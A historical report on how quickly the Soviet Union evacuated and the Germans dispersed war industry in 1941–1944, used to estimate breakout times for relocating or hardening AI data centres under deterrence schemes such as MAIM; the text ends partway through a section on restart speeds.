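# How fast the Soviet Union and Germany relocated war industry, 1941–1945, and what it implies for AI data centres

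## What are the two cases, and why compare them with AI data centres?

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union and Germany each moved a large part of their arms industry. In 1941 the Soviet Union sent factories east by rail, ahead of the invading German army. In 1944 Germany broke up its aircraft plants and spread the work over hundreds of small sites, and began moving some of it underground, to protect it from Allied bombing. This report uses *relocation* for any such move of production to a safer place. The two cases are relevant again because companies now concentrate the training and running of advanced AI models in very large data centres, and some proposals for keeping the peace between AI powers depend on those data centres staying where a rival can hit them.

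### Two wartime relocations

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, many of the plants that armed the Red Army were in the south and west of the country, in the invaders' path. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1992), in *Barbarossa*, says this was partly because it was always cheaper to expand output where production already existed. The other reason was fear, as the idea that an invader might get deep into Soviet territory had become treasonous by the last years before the war. Officials talked of spreading capacity into the interior but did nothing, and nobody planned how to evacuate the factories.

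*Evacuation*, moving a plant's equipment and workers out of reach of an advancing army, was therefore improvised at first. The government set up a Council for Evacuation on 24 June, two days into the war, and a handful of senior officials ran the work with little regard for the ordinary economic plans. The big munitions plants went to the Urals and western Siberia, hundreds of kilometres to the east. By mid-autumn the Germans had taken Kiev, were besieging Leningrad and threatened Moscow, so a factory that delayed its move might not get out. According to Harrison, the regions that received the machines lacked most of the other things a factory needs: workers, housing, food, electric power, transport links and metal parts.

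In Germany, the threat to war industry came from Allied bombing. The main evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a body of civilians and officers who inspected German plants, seized records and questioned officials as the war ended. The Survey dates the attack on the German aircraft industry to the summer of 1943. The heaviest attack came in the last week of February 1944, when Allied bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants. Within a few weeks, they had hit every German aircraft plant the Allies knew of.

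Germany responded with *dispersal*, splitting one large plant's work among many smaller sites so that no single attack could stop it. Some of this had begun after the 1943 raids. After the February 1944 raids, responsibility for aircraft production passed from the air force to Albert Speer's armaments ministry, and an emergency body called the Fighter Staff (*Jägerstab*) ran fighter production and its dispersal from about 1 March to 1 August 1944. Germany also turned to *hardening*, protecting sites with rock, earth or thick concrete. It helped that the industry had a good deal of *slack capacity*, meaning plant and machines it had not fully used before the move, and that machine tools often still worked after bombs had wrecked the building around them.

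Soviet managers had a single deadline, the arrival of the German army, and had to move everything a long way. Any plant the army overran was lost to the Soviet war effort until the Red Army came back. German managers faced air raids with no fixed date, and could keep some lines running while they moved others. When bombers damaged a plant, its managers could dig out the machines and choose between repairing and moving. Once moved, the Soviet plants were beyond the German army's reach, whereas the small German sites were still within range of the bombers and their protection was that they were poor targets.

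### Why the question has returned

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data-centre facilities in the Middle East belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted the power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline even if the chips are untouched. This report therefore uses *AI compute* to mean the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the power, cooling and networks they need.

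A year before those strikes, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, based a theory of deterrence on the same weakness. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that alone had superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps even cancelling their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise not to use those weapons, so they would try to stop such a project if they saw it nearing success. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage (poisoned training data, corrupted model files, faults in the cooling or the power supply), then openly attack the data centres. If every state expects this, racing for sole control of superintelligence looks much less attractive.

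MAIM threatens pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) insist on this difference in their reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Protecting missiles well tends to steady nuclear deterrence, because it guarantees that a victim can strike back, but MAIM works only while data centres are exposed, so protecting them well would undo it.

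Hendrycks and Khoja expect the exposure to last for some time. They argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for a state to put them underground easily, and that protecting them would slow the state down in the race. They also want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, as a precedent for powers deliberately keeping themselves vulnerable. Brookings is also doubtful about hardening, because the reinforced or underground buildings available are costly and may not reliably withstand sustained drone swarms or the loss of outside power.

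Other parts of the theory are in dispute. For example, Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can observe a rival's progress well enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open research question. The German war economy offers one example of why disabling a large plant may take repeated attacks. Leuna, the largest of the synthetic oil plants, was too complex to break up and disperse easily, so its workers repaired it on site and had it partly running about ten days after the first raid. The Allies needed 22 attacks over a year to hold it to an average of 9 percent of capacity.

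A more recent proposal would use a treaty to keep each side's new data centres vulnerable to the other. In 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a deal in which the United States and China would either fit new data centres with kill switches that the rival controls or build them in third countries (the Americans in Mongolia, the Chinese in Canada). If the deal broke down, each side could then destroy the other's new compute without bloodshed.

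Both schemes fail if a state can leave its exposed position quickly. *Breakout time* is the time from the start of such a move until a rival can no longer disable the AI compute. Suppose the rival needs a month to notice the move, decide on a response and strike. The deterrent then survives a breakout time of two years but not one of three weeks. The breakout is not complete while the chips sit in a tunnel without power or cooling, because they cannot yet train or run anything.

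*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses "breakout" in a different sense, to mean a secret advance in AI capability during an agreed pause, and it does not model burying or moving hardware. It is still useful for showing how much a few months can matter. In its illustrative example, the time available for a country to respond to a secret advance shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, and voluntary cooperation can no longer be supported once that time drops below 6.89 months.

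### Five stages, each with its own speed

A relocation has five stages: decision, dismantling, transport, preparation of the receiving site, and return to full output. The *receiving site* is where workers set up the moved equipment again, including the site's buildings, power, water, transport and housing.

The Soviet Union took two days to decide, counting from the invasion to the creation of the Council for Evacuation, or years, counting from when officials first talked about moving capacity inland. Germany's decision time also depends on which events are counted. The Fighter Staff started more than half a year after the attack on the aircraft plants began, but some firms had begun to disperse in the meantime.

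The speed of dismantling and transporting a factory depends on workers, cranes, wagons and track, and production at the old site normally stops at some point during this work. Preparation of the receiving site can begin long before dismantling starts if somebody has planned for it, but nobody had in the Soviet case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft scheme for gathering AI chips into monitored centres, describes the same obstacle: finding the large data centres could take days or weeks, but bringing the chips together could take longer because states might first have to build facilities to house them.

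The last stage is easy to overlook. A first tank or aircraft shows that the new line can work, but gives little indication of when a line with untrained workers and irregular parts deliveries will match the old one. So two measures are needed. *Time to first output* runs from the order to move until the new site delivers its first product. *Time to recovery* runs from the same order until output returns to its pre-move level. Neither includes the time a government took to decide on the move.

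The stages also overlap, so the slowest one can determine how long the whole move takes. Suppose dismantling takes half a month, transport takes one month, and preparing the receiving site takes six months from the day of the order. If crews start dismantling at once, the equipment arrives after a month and a half and then sits in crates for four and a half months, so faster trains would not restart production any sooner. It would be far better to keep the old plant running for those four and a half months and then move it, which cuts the stoppage before installation from six months to one and a half. Managers can sometimes wait under intermittent bombing, but often cannot when an army is approaching.

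For a data centre, the same choice involves a trade-off between a shorter breakout time and less lost output. A state could build a protected site while its exposed one kept running, and lose hardly any computing, but the rival would have the whole construction period to act. Removing the chips at once might shorten the exposure, but the state couldn't use them until the new site was ready.

### What counts as a loss

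*Months of lost output* is the output lost through a move, divided by the plant's monthly output before it. For example, a plant making 100 units a month might stop completely for two months on the day of the order, then climb steadily back to 100 over the next four. It loses two months of output during the stoppage and another two during the climb, when it averages half its old output. The total is four months of lost output, or 400 units. The plant's time to recovery is six months, and its first product appears just after two.

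That answer assumes that the plant would otherwise have kept making 100 units a month. One could also measure the loss against the official plan, or against what would have happened if the plant had stayed where it was. The table uses the same plant and the same actual output, 200 units over the six months, and changes only the comparison. The plan of 150 a month and both fates for an unmoved plant are invented.

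| Compared with | Expected output over six months | Loss | Months of lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier output, 100 a month | 600 | 400 | 4 |
| Official plan, 150 a month | 900 | 700 | 7 |
| No move, and bombing holds the plant to 60 a month | 360 | 160 | 1.6 |
| No move, and the enemy captures the plant after one month | 100 | a gain of 100 | −1 |

The wartime figures also depend on the baseline. According to Harrison, Soviet aircraft production fell by over half, from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely more than 1,000 in the fourth. But factories had also made about 1,000 a month in the first half of the year, so compared with that period, output did not fall. In December, they met only 39 percent of the aircraft programme. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the evacuation on output, because supplies of coal and electric power also fell by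 a third between the two halves of the year, which would have hurt production even at factories that never moved.

In Germany, monthly acceptances of the Me-109, the standard single-engined fighter, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December. The Bombing Survey attributes part of the drop to dispersal and a further, undetermined part to poor weather, which reduced acceptance flights. But the German air force reportedly accepted 39,807 aircraft of all types in 1944, against 15,596 in 1942, before the plants had been attacked. The comparison with 1942 therefore shows no loss from dispersal. A loss appears only in comparison with what the same factories would have built under the same bombing if they had not been dispersed, and that figure is unknown.

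## How did the Soviet Union move its factories in 1941?

To judge what was lost in the evacuation, one has to know which plants left, when they left and how much of each arrived, but Soviet officials kept poor records of all this. Holmes (2011), in *Putting Up Moscow*, followed the Russian education ministry's move to the city of Kirov through the files of the Council for Evacuation, and describes those files as incomplete and often contradictory. Officials issued orders, repeatedly reversed them and sometimes never carried them out. An institution with papers for one town might end up in another.

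Figures for single plants are easier to check than national totals. Ermolov's *Evacuation of Factories of Armor Industry in 1941* (2010) compares the government's orders with later reports on the wagons, machines and workers that arrived. Its figures cover only tank plants and their suppliers, and aircraft or ammunition plants may have fared differently.

### Plans before the war

Harrison's finding that nobody planned the evacuation has broad support. Edwards says in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* that Stalin feared such planning would encourage defeatism. In an article on the defence industry, the historian Mikhail Mukhin concludes that in June 1941 the Soviet Union had no single comprehensive plan for evacuating its defence plants or industry as a whole.

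However, *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, a Stockholm School of Economics policy brief on newly opened archives in Chelyabinsk, reports that Soviet planners did have evacuation projects before the war. These listed important factories near the border, within range of enemy bombers, and well-prepared places in the interior to receive them. The brief gives no example of a factory that moved under such a project in 1941, and it concedes that the pre-war mobilisation plans did not cover disasters on Soviet territory. Both accounts can be right, since officials could have drawn up lists for a strip along the frontier and still have had nothing ready for a German advance to Kharkov and the outskirts of Moscow.

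The new industry of the 1930s was more useful than any of these projects. Uralvagonzavod, a huge railway-wagon works at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, made its own steel and had large areas of floor space still without machines. The tractor plant at Chelyabinsk, also in the Urals, was preparing to build the KV heavy tank when the war began. Although the government had not built either plant as a refuge for western factories, evacuated tank plants sent there could use existing workshops, stocks of materials and some housing, which they would not have had in an empty field.

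### From the order to the loaded train

The leading figures in the Council for Evacuation were three senior politicians, Lazar Kaganovich, Alexei Kosygin and Nikolai Shvernik, and by early August Shvernik was its head. The Council told factories which cities to move to, but the State Defence Committee, the war cabinet that Stalin formed on 30 June, decided where the big tank plants would go. The people's commissar for the industry, in effect its minister, then wrote detailed orders for each plant.

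The central authorities also sent representatives with special powers to the threatened regions and to those that would receive the plants. In Ukraine, Nikita Khrushchev took charge of moving industry, according to Fassbender's *The Transfer of Soviet Factories During World War II*, a personal website's summary of several general histories.

Workers dismantled their own plants, packed the machines into goods wagons and travelled east with them, sometimes under bombing. *Fortress Dark and Stern* (Goldman and Filtzer, 2021), an archival history of the Soviet home front, reports that some at first refused to dismantle factories they thought of as theirs, though many more risked their lives to do it. Defence plants and defence workers had the highest priority. Crews left the buildings behind and took the specialised machinery, which was harder to replace. At the Ilyich works in Mariupol, which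 made armour plate, managers began in July with the rarest equipment, including a rolling mill that filled 800 wagons. They later evacuated a 2,300-tonne press.

Ermolov considers the tank industry's first move its best. On 5 July, the State Defence Committee ordered the diesel-engine shop of the Kirov Works, a giant plant in Leningrad, to move to a turbine plant in Sverdlovsk in the Urals. Crews loaded all of each section's production equipment onto one train so that it would arrive together. By 23 July, all 16 trains had left, carrying 1,022 pieces of equipment, about 1,000 tonnes of materials and unfinished parts, 3,260 workers and about 6,000 family members. The last train reached Sverdlovsk by 15 August, 41 days after the order, and crews there quickly unloaded and installed the machines.

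This move was easier than later ones because the crews were moving only one shop, the front was still some way off, and they could take all of the shop's workers. Even so, the Committee had wanted the machines installed by 10 August, five days before the last train was due to arrive.

In September, planners tried to do the same for four much larger plants: tank plant No. 183, engine plant No. 75 and the tractor plant, all in Kharkov, and the Ilyich works in Mariupol. On the 12th, the State Defence Committee ordered each plant to move in two halves. Half the machines and workers would leave at once, and the rest would follow only once the first half was producing at the new site. Plant No. 183 was to keep building at least seven tanks a day in the meantime.

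The orders for this move were detailed. Planners worked out that the four plants would need 14,090 wagons, including 20 special transporters for the heaviest loads from Mariupol. They told each plant to send an advance party under its chief engineer to prepare the receiving site. Builders at Nizhny Tagil were to put up wooden houses for 40,000 people by 1 January 1942, and the timber commissariat had to supply 8,000 wagonloads of wood for the houses.

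Ermolov calls the plan well thought out but detached from reality, because it required more time than the Soviets had. On 15 September, three days after the order, German tank groups encircled the armies defending Kiev, and after that the Red Army could not hold eastern Ukraine. The Committee dropped the two-stage plan on 4 October. On 7 October, Vyacheslav Malyshev, the commissar for the tank industry, passed on the new order to the plants, which were to send everything by 15 October.

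The authorities also kept changing destinations. When Malyshev first proposed Nizhny Tagil for the Kirov Works in July, the government had already promised the site to two aircraft plants. Six days later the Committee gave the site to the Kirov Works, but then sent the Kirov Works to Chelyabinsk because the Kharkov plants needed Nizhny Tagil. Another Leningrad tank plant, No. 174, received orders to move first to Chelyabinsk and then to Chkalov (now Orenburg). It had not finished unloading there when the Committee decided, in March 1942, to merge it with a plant in Omsk, so it had to move again.

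### Wagons and journey times

According to Holmes, an average of 165,000 wagons of industrial equipment went east each month in the second half of 1941, or about a million in total. The 14,090 wagons planned for the four southern tank plants were less than a tenth of an average month's traffic, so these plants were competing with a great many others for wagons. Goldman and Filtzer count the shortage of goods wagons among the main obstacles to the evacuation.

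Most of the tank industry went to cities in the Urals, between Kirov and Tyumen. Kirov is about 850 kilometres north-east of Moscow, and Tyumen, in western Siberia, is 2,144 kilometres east of Moscow.

The railways became much slower as the evacuation went on. The trip from Moscow to Kirov normally took about twelve hours. The first group of education ministry staff left on 16 July and took five days, because troop trains were going the other way and evacuated machinery was going the same way. In October, one member of staff took twelve days on the same route, and other travellers and baggage took at least seventeen.

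| Moscow to Kirov, about 850 km | Journey time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 12 hours | about 70 km/h |
| July 1941 | 5 days | about 7 km/h |
| October 1941, faster case | 12 days | about 3 km/h |
| October 1941, slower case | 17 days or more | about 2 km/h |

These were office workers, and a train carrying machine tools may have had higher priority. But troop trains had priority over all evacuation trains, and the Stockholm School of Economics brief mentions evacuation trains standing in sidings for many days. The diesel shop's last trains left Leningrad by 23 July and had arrived by 15 August, so they may have taken up to about three weeks.

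A good manager could reduce the confusion. The Kolomna locomotive works near Moscow, which also built tanks, moved to Kirov in October. Its director posted a representative at every station along the route, so he always knew where his trains were. The works filled 3,260 wagons with 2,590 pieces of equipment, 4,840 employees and 5,192 family members, and its losses were very small.

By December, the main problem had become finding and delivering equipment already moved out of danger. On 25 December the government replaced the Council for Evacuation with a committee for clearing stranded freight. It reorganised the system twice more in the spring of 1942, and the military ended up in control of the railways.

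### Did the mass evacuation wait until October?

Edwards divides the evacuation into two waves, one from late June to the end of December 1941 and a second in the summer and autumn of 1942. The first wave followed the front. In July, plants began leaving the Baltic republics, Ukraine and the western regions of Russia. Zaporozhstal, a large steelworks on the lower Dnieper, was emptied between 19 August and 5 September. Kharkov's plants followed in September and October, and Moscow's in October. On the afternoon of 16 October, Stalin ordered many factories and government offices out of the capital.

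Mukhin argues that organisational errors delayed the start of the mass evacuation of defence plants until October. Ermolov's dates for the tank industry allow a partial test of this claim.

| Tank production | First order | Order to move without delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirov Works, diesel shop (Leningrad) | 5 July | 5 July | All trains arrived by 15 August |
| Kirov Works, tank shops (Leningrad) | 11 July, then postponed | 26 August | Germans cut the last railway on 29 August |
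| Kharkov plants and Mariupol | 12 September, in two halves | 4 October | Germans entered Kharkov on 25 October |
| Moscow plants (KIM, No. 37 and Podolsk) | 9 October, partly on hold | 19 October | Most of the equipment left safely |

The claim is fairly accurate for the largest tank plants. The Committee ordered the complete and immediate removal of the Kharkov and Moscow plants only in October, more than a hundred days after the invasion. It ordered the Leningrad plants out in August, but the Germans cut the line three days later. Harrison's account also supports the claim, since he says aircraft and armour production fell behind in the autumn because so many factories were being moved.

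The claim is too strong for industry in general, since the diesel shop and Zaporozhstal had left by early September. The wagon figures are also hard to reconcile with a start in October. If hardly any equipment had moved before then, the railways would have had to carry about 330,000 wagonloads of it a month for the rest of the year, twice the average that Holmes gives. Some of that traffic was civilian, so the figures do not show when the defence plants left, but a good deal of industry must have been moving in the summer.

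The delay also probably wasn't purely an organisational error. Leaders hoped to stop the Germans on the Dnieper, and the long defence of Kiev encouraged them. They also knew that moving a plant would stop its production. On 10 October, with the Germans advancing on Moscow, the State Defence Committee forbade the Moscow plants to remove machinery used for the T-60 light tank and told them to raise output to 30–35 tanks a day. Nine days later it ordered them to evacuate. Ermolov thinks earlier decisions would have cut the losses substantially, but he isn't surprised that leaders waited in regions that were not yet in immediate danger.

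Leningrad lost the most by waiting. The city's railway link was cut 49 days after the first order to move the Kirov Works' tank shops, and the whole move of the diesel shop had taken less time than that. In October the government tried to get the rest out across Lake Ladoga and to fly out 10,500 skilled workers. The removal of equipment slowed sharply once the lake froze and resumed only the following summer. Some of the machines and workers stayed in the city until the siege ended.

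The second wave, in 1942, was smaller and followed the German offensive towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus, which reached places that had looked safe a year earlier. In September 1941, for example, planners had assigned part of the Kharkov tractor plant's equipment to two factories in Stalingrad.

### How many plants moved, and where they went

The published totals range from about 1,350 to as many as 50,000. Most of the difference comes from what the historians chose to count.

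| Total | What it includes | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | Large defence enterprises | Second half of 1941 | Mukhin |
| 1,523 | Large enterprises involved in defence production | 1941 and 1942 | Edwards |
| More than 2,400 | Industrial enterprises | To autumn 1942 | Goldman and Filtzer |
| Up to 50,000 | Every factory, down to small workshops | Not stated | Fassbender |

The often-quoted total of 2,593 enterprises also covers all plants, large and small, so it is comparable to Goldman and Filtzer's figure. The gap of 173 between the two lowest totals is harder to explain. Edwards includes 1942, which Mukhin leaves out, but the two may also define "defence" differently.

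Two historians using the same definition could still reach different numbers, because plants split and merged during the move. Planners divided the Kharkov tractor plant among five factories in the Urals and on the Volga. They combined the three Moscow plants with two factories already in Sverdlovsk to form one new plant there. A historian counting departures would record one plant from Kharkov and three from Moscow, while one counting arrivals could record five and one. This may be partly why regional archives can produce high numbers. Researchers in Chelyabinsk have found that 329 enterprises from 27 commissariats moved, whole or in part, to the southern Urals alone, far more than historians had assumed.

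A count of plants also gives a small workshop the same weight as a tank works. Holmes avoids this problem with a rough estimate that perhaps as much as one-eighth of the country's industrial assets moved, including most of the defence industry.

The Urals, western Siberia and Central Asia were the three main receiving areas. Some plants went only as far as the Volga or the Kirov region. The Kirov region took 115 enterprises and about a quarter of a million people, equal to a tenth of its earlier population. Fassbender says that 226 plants from Ukraine and the Donets Basin went south-east to the Caucasus. The four southern tank plants, however, were all ordered to the Urals or the Volga.

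Estimates of the number of people who moved vary widely, from 16.5 million to 25 million, because millions fled without registering. Most of the people who moved had no connection to the factories, and those who travelled outside the industrial evacuation were mostly women, children and old people. The number of workers who arrived with each plant is far more informative about the war industry.

### What stayed behind and what went missing

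Ermolov concludes that a considerable amount of machinery stayed in Kharkov. About 1,500 wagons of evacuated equipment reached Uralvagonzavod from all sources, although the original plan had been for 2,100 from plant No. 183 alone. Yet as soon as the last trains had left Kharkov, officials certified that the plants had removed all their production equipment, unfinished parts and stocks, apart from some boilers, cranes, compressors and common materials.

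The plants lost a larger share of their workers than of their machines. Plant No. 183 employed 17,988 workers and 3,591 engineers and technicians in 1940, but it brought only 2,859 workers (about 16 percent) and 1,456 engineers and technicians (about 41 percent) to Nizhny Tagil. Planners had apparently never meant to take everybody. Ermolov estimates from the housing they ordered that they expected about 15,000 employees from No. 183 and the Mariupol works together, but only 5,966 came. To fill the gap, the authorities sent people from at least four other factories and 900 labour conscripts from Moscow.

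There would not have been enough housing for all 15,000 employees and their families in any case. By the end of February 1942, builders had finished housing for 20,000 people instead of 40,000, and much of it was dugouts.

The Moscow plants had more time and nearly twice the wagons the government had first allotted them. They got almost all their equipment out, but only 3,513 of their 11,527 employees arrived in Sverdlovsk. Some of the others had moved elsewhere with secondary lines of work, such as ammunition and motorcycle engines, so not all of them were lost to war production. Even so, the calm evacuation near Moscow, like the rushed one from Kharkov, seems to have moved equipment more successfully than workers.

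Managers had orders to destroy what they could not move. Lazar Korduner, the chief engineer of the Kharkov tractor plant, had worked on it since the first day of its construction. As the Germans approached, he blew it up and came home in tears. Goldman and Filtzer quote a relative who remembered him comparing it to killing his own daughter.

Heavy industry seems to have lost a greater share of its plants than the arms industry did. In the Donets Basin (the Donbas), the coal and steel region of eastern Ukraine, the Germans threatened 64 steelworks in 1941 and the Soviet Union saved 17, or about 27 percent. Fassbender, who gives this figure, does not say whether "saved" means a complete works or only some of its machines. The difference matters because crews sometimes moved only part of a works. At Mariupol, they removed two rolling mills completely, most or some of a third mill, and only single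 parts of three others. The retreating Soviets also abandoned large stocks of raw and refined materials.

Other equipment left safely but then went missing on the railways. On 1 January 1942, 470 of the 3,513 wagons sent by the Moscow plants, or 13 percent, had still not arrived. On 30 December 1941, 320 wagons from plant No. 183, 235 from plant No. 75 and 700 from Mariupol had not arrived either, more than two months after the last of them had left. Ermolov counts these 1,255 wagons as lost.

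That may overstate the loss to the country. Some equipment stood in wagons for months before railway officials dealt with it, so part of the missing freight could have turned up later in 1942. Ermolov also found that the tank plants made up some of their losses with "undocumented freight", railway cargo whose owner nobody could identify. A machine tool that never reached Nizhny Tagil could therefore have been in use at another factory.

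## How soon did the evacuated Soviet plants produce again?

Several big tank and aircraft plants turned out a first product about two months after their final evacuation order. The Kharkov tank plant took five to six months to regain its old monthly output, and for most other plants the date of recovery is uncertain. Blank cells in the table mark unconfirmed dates.

| Plant and destination | Order to move | Last train out | First product | Return to earlier monthly output |
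|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank plant No. 183, Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil | 12 September 1941; complete move 4 October | By late October | 8 December | March 1942 |
| Kirov Works tank shops, Leningrad to Chelyabinsk | 11 July; immediate move 26 August | Equipment still leaving in summer 1942 | By end of September, mostly the Chelyabinsk plant's own work | By March 1942 |
| Kirov Works diesel shop, Leningrad to Sverdlovsk | 5 July | 23 July | By end of 1941 | |
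| Moscow tank plants to Sverdlovsk | 9 October; go-ahead 19 October | | 15 December | |
| Tank plant No. 174, Leningrad to Chkalov, then Omsk | 11 September | | June 1942 | |
| Aircraft plant No. 1, Moscow to Kuibyshev | 8 October | About early November | | |
| Aircraft plant No. 18, Voronezh to Kuibyshev | 9 October | | 10 December | |
| Zaporozhstal steelworks, Zaporozhye to the Urals | | 5 September | | |

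### The Kharkov tank plant

The October order required plant No. 183 to start building tanks at Nizhny Tagil by 15 November, and Malyshev, the tank commissar, moved that date forward by fifteen days. Ermolov found that the plant assembled its first 25 tanks on 8 December, 65 days after the order to move without delay and 87 days after the original order. The plant's required minimum at Kharkov was seven tanks a day, a rate at which 25 tanks would have taken less than four days.

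Crews had assembled these tanks from parts they had brought from Kharkov. The plant ran into trouble when it had to make the parts itself, which took foundries, machine tools and a steady supply of steel, whereas assembly took fitters and floor space. Ermolov suspects that the director, Maksarev, rushed too much to unload his machines and report them running, and gave too little thought to where they should stand.

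The planners expected far more. An order of 27 December, translated by the Soviet armour website Tank Archives (2019), required the plant to produce 430 T-34s in January, about twice the Kharkov minimum. In February Maksarev lost his post for several months because of the production problems. Isaak Zaltsman, the director of the Kirov Works, replaced him, and in March the plant's monthly output passed the Kharkov level.

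Ermolov gives no month-by-month series for No. 183, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how many months of output it lost. The estimate below uses 30-day months and an old rate of seven tanks a day. It assumes that production stopped on 15 October, the deadline for clearing the plant. It also assumes that the plant made only the 25 tanks in December and that output then rose evenly to the old rate in March.

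| Period | At the old rate | Estimated output | Tanks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October to 30 November | 315 | 0 | 315 |
| December | 210 | 25 | 185 |
| January | 210 | 87 | 123 |
| February | 210 | 148 | 62 |
| Total | 945 | 260 | 685 |

The loss comes to 685 tanks, or 3.3 months of output. It would be 4.4 months if the plant had made nothing in January and February, and 2.4 months if it had regained its old rate on 1 January. The true Kharkov rate was probably above seven a day, which would raise the number of tanks lost but hardly change the number of months. The estimate leaves out any output lost in Kharkov between 12 September and mid-October, when crews were already removing machines. It includes losses unrelated to the move, such as those from shortages of coal or power.

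T-34 deliveries to the front jumped only in May 1942, about two months after the plant had recovered, according to Tank Archives (2022), which draws on a table of tank arrivals.

### The Kirov Works and the other tank plants

The Kirov Works seems to have restarted much faster, but only because the Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant was already preparing to build the same tank. The Presidential Library's *Region during Great Patriotic War* lists a decree on KV-1 production at Chelyabinsk dated 1 July 1941, ten days before the first order to prepare the Leningrad tank shops for evacuation.

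Chelyabinsk built 73 tanks in the third quarter of 1941. Few of the machines used to build them could have come from the Kirov Works' tank shops in Leningrad, because the Germans cut the city's last railway at the end of August.

On 6 October, the tank commissariat renamed the tractor plant the Kirov factory, according to an order in Tank Archives' *What's in a Name?* (2019). It also renamed the heavy-engineering works in Sverdlovsk after Leningrad's Izhora Works, which made tank hulls, and joined the two into one combine. Anyone who later looked up the Kirov factory's output would therefore have found it building tanks in the Urals in October, when much of the original factory was still in Leningrad. Tank Archives' *Blockade KVs* (2014) reproduces an exchange from 19 November in which Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, complained to the Leningrad leadership that the evacuation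 was behind schedule. He asked whether the besieged city could start making KV tanks again, since it still had about 300 sets of stamped armour and enough plate for 200 more.

Chelyabinsk built 514 tanks in 1941, 441 of them in the last quarter, or about 147 a month. Ermolov calls this the record among the relocated tank plants and attributes it partly to the pre-war preparations. Zaltsman also took risks to save time, such as installing machine tools in half-built workshops without concrete bases. Leningrad may have contributed mainly people in those months, since the government had planned to fly out 5,000 Kirov workers by 25 October.

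The other tank plants had no such head start. The Kirov diesel shop, whose move was the best organised of all, was supposed to be ready for production by 1 September and to build 500 engines by the end of the year, but it built 204. The new plant in Sverdlovsk that combined the three Moscow tank works delivered its first tank on 15 December, 57 days after the go-ahead to leave and 20 days later than promised. By 1 January it was running 1,286 of the 1,842 machine tools delivered and had passed another 400 on to other factories.

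Plant No. 174 was the slowest. The order of 27 December called for 210 light tanks from it in January, but it never built a tank at Chkalov. It moved again, to Omsk, and began producing T-34s there in June 1942, about nine months after the order to leave Leningrad. In December 1942 it made 110, although the plan was for 250 a month by then. Ermolov concludes that all the main tank plants had passed their old output by March 1942, but this can't be true of No. 174.

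He attributes the recovery of the plants that had recovered to the capacity of the factories that took them in and to simpler production methods. The March 1942 comparison therefore overstates recovery. At Nizhny Tagil, for example, it compares the old Kharkov plant with one that had merged with one of the largest works in the Urals.

### Aircraft plants at Kuibyshev

In 1940 the government began building two aircraft plants and an aero-engine plant at Bezymyanka, a railway station 18 kilometres from the Volga city of Kuibyshev, now Samara (Gritsevich and Samogorov, 2025, *Planning Organization of Industrial Properties Evacuated to Kuybyshev*). The builders were due to finish by 1 February 1942. When the State Defence Committee ordered plant No. 1 to leave Moscow on 8 October 1941, and No. 18 to leave Voronezh the next day, it could send each to a half-built aircraft factory. On 28 October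 the commissariat formally merged each plant with its host factory.

Plant No. 1 was supposed to move without a break in production. It built the MiG-3 fighter and the Il-2 ground-attack plane, and the front needed the Il-2 more urgently. According to Kostyrchenko, in *The Aviation Industry of the USSR*, the plan was to move the MiG-3 line first and keep making Il-2s in Moscow until the first MiGs were being assembled at Kuibyshev. This resembled the two-stage plan for Kharkov and was threatened by the same enemy advance.

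Kostyrchenko also says that all of Moscow's aircraft plants had left by the beginning of November, except for heavy forging and pressing equipment and some common materials. That is hard to reconcile with his wagon figures. At the end of October the plants had filled 10,791 wagons and needed about 7,000 more.

Plant No. 18 completed its first Il-2 at Kuibyshev on 10 December 1941, 62 days after the order. The date comes from a popular article in Military Review, *Ode to plant number 18*, which prints the year as 1942, almost certainly by mistake. *Death under the heading "Secret"*, on the same site, supports 1941 because it reports that the Kuibyshev plants were delivering two or three months after they moved. An aircraft finished that soon may well have contained many parts from Voronezh.

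### Steelworks

A steelworks can't restart just by reassembling its evacuated equipment, because builders must first lay foundations for the furnaces and rolling mills at the new site. The September plan for Nizhny Tagil, for example, called for two more open-hearth furnaces and the foundation for a rolling mill by 1 December, which gave the builders about eleven weeks.

The Stockholm School of Economics brief mentions a report on the evacuation from Zaporozhye to Magnitogorsk, the steel city in the southern Urals, but gives no restart date for Zaporozhstal.

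The best-known figure for heavy industry is 75 days, the time builders reportedly took to re-establish a Moscow steelworks in the Urals in the winter of 1941. *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War* (Harrison, 1990) takes the figure from the memoirs of Semyon Ginzburg, the wartime commissar for construction. Ginzburg had an obvious interest in making his builders look fast, and admitted that even some experienced builders had thought such a schedule doubtful. The 75 days also appear to cover only construction, so the time from the order to the first steel would have to include dismantling and the journey, unless the builders had started before the equipment arrived.

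### What made a restart fast or slow

Dismantling a plant rarely caused the delay. Workers took apart the Taganrog aircraft factory in three days and two aircraft plants in Zaporozhye in four, according to Kostyrchenko, while the longest journeys took up to four months.

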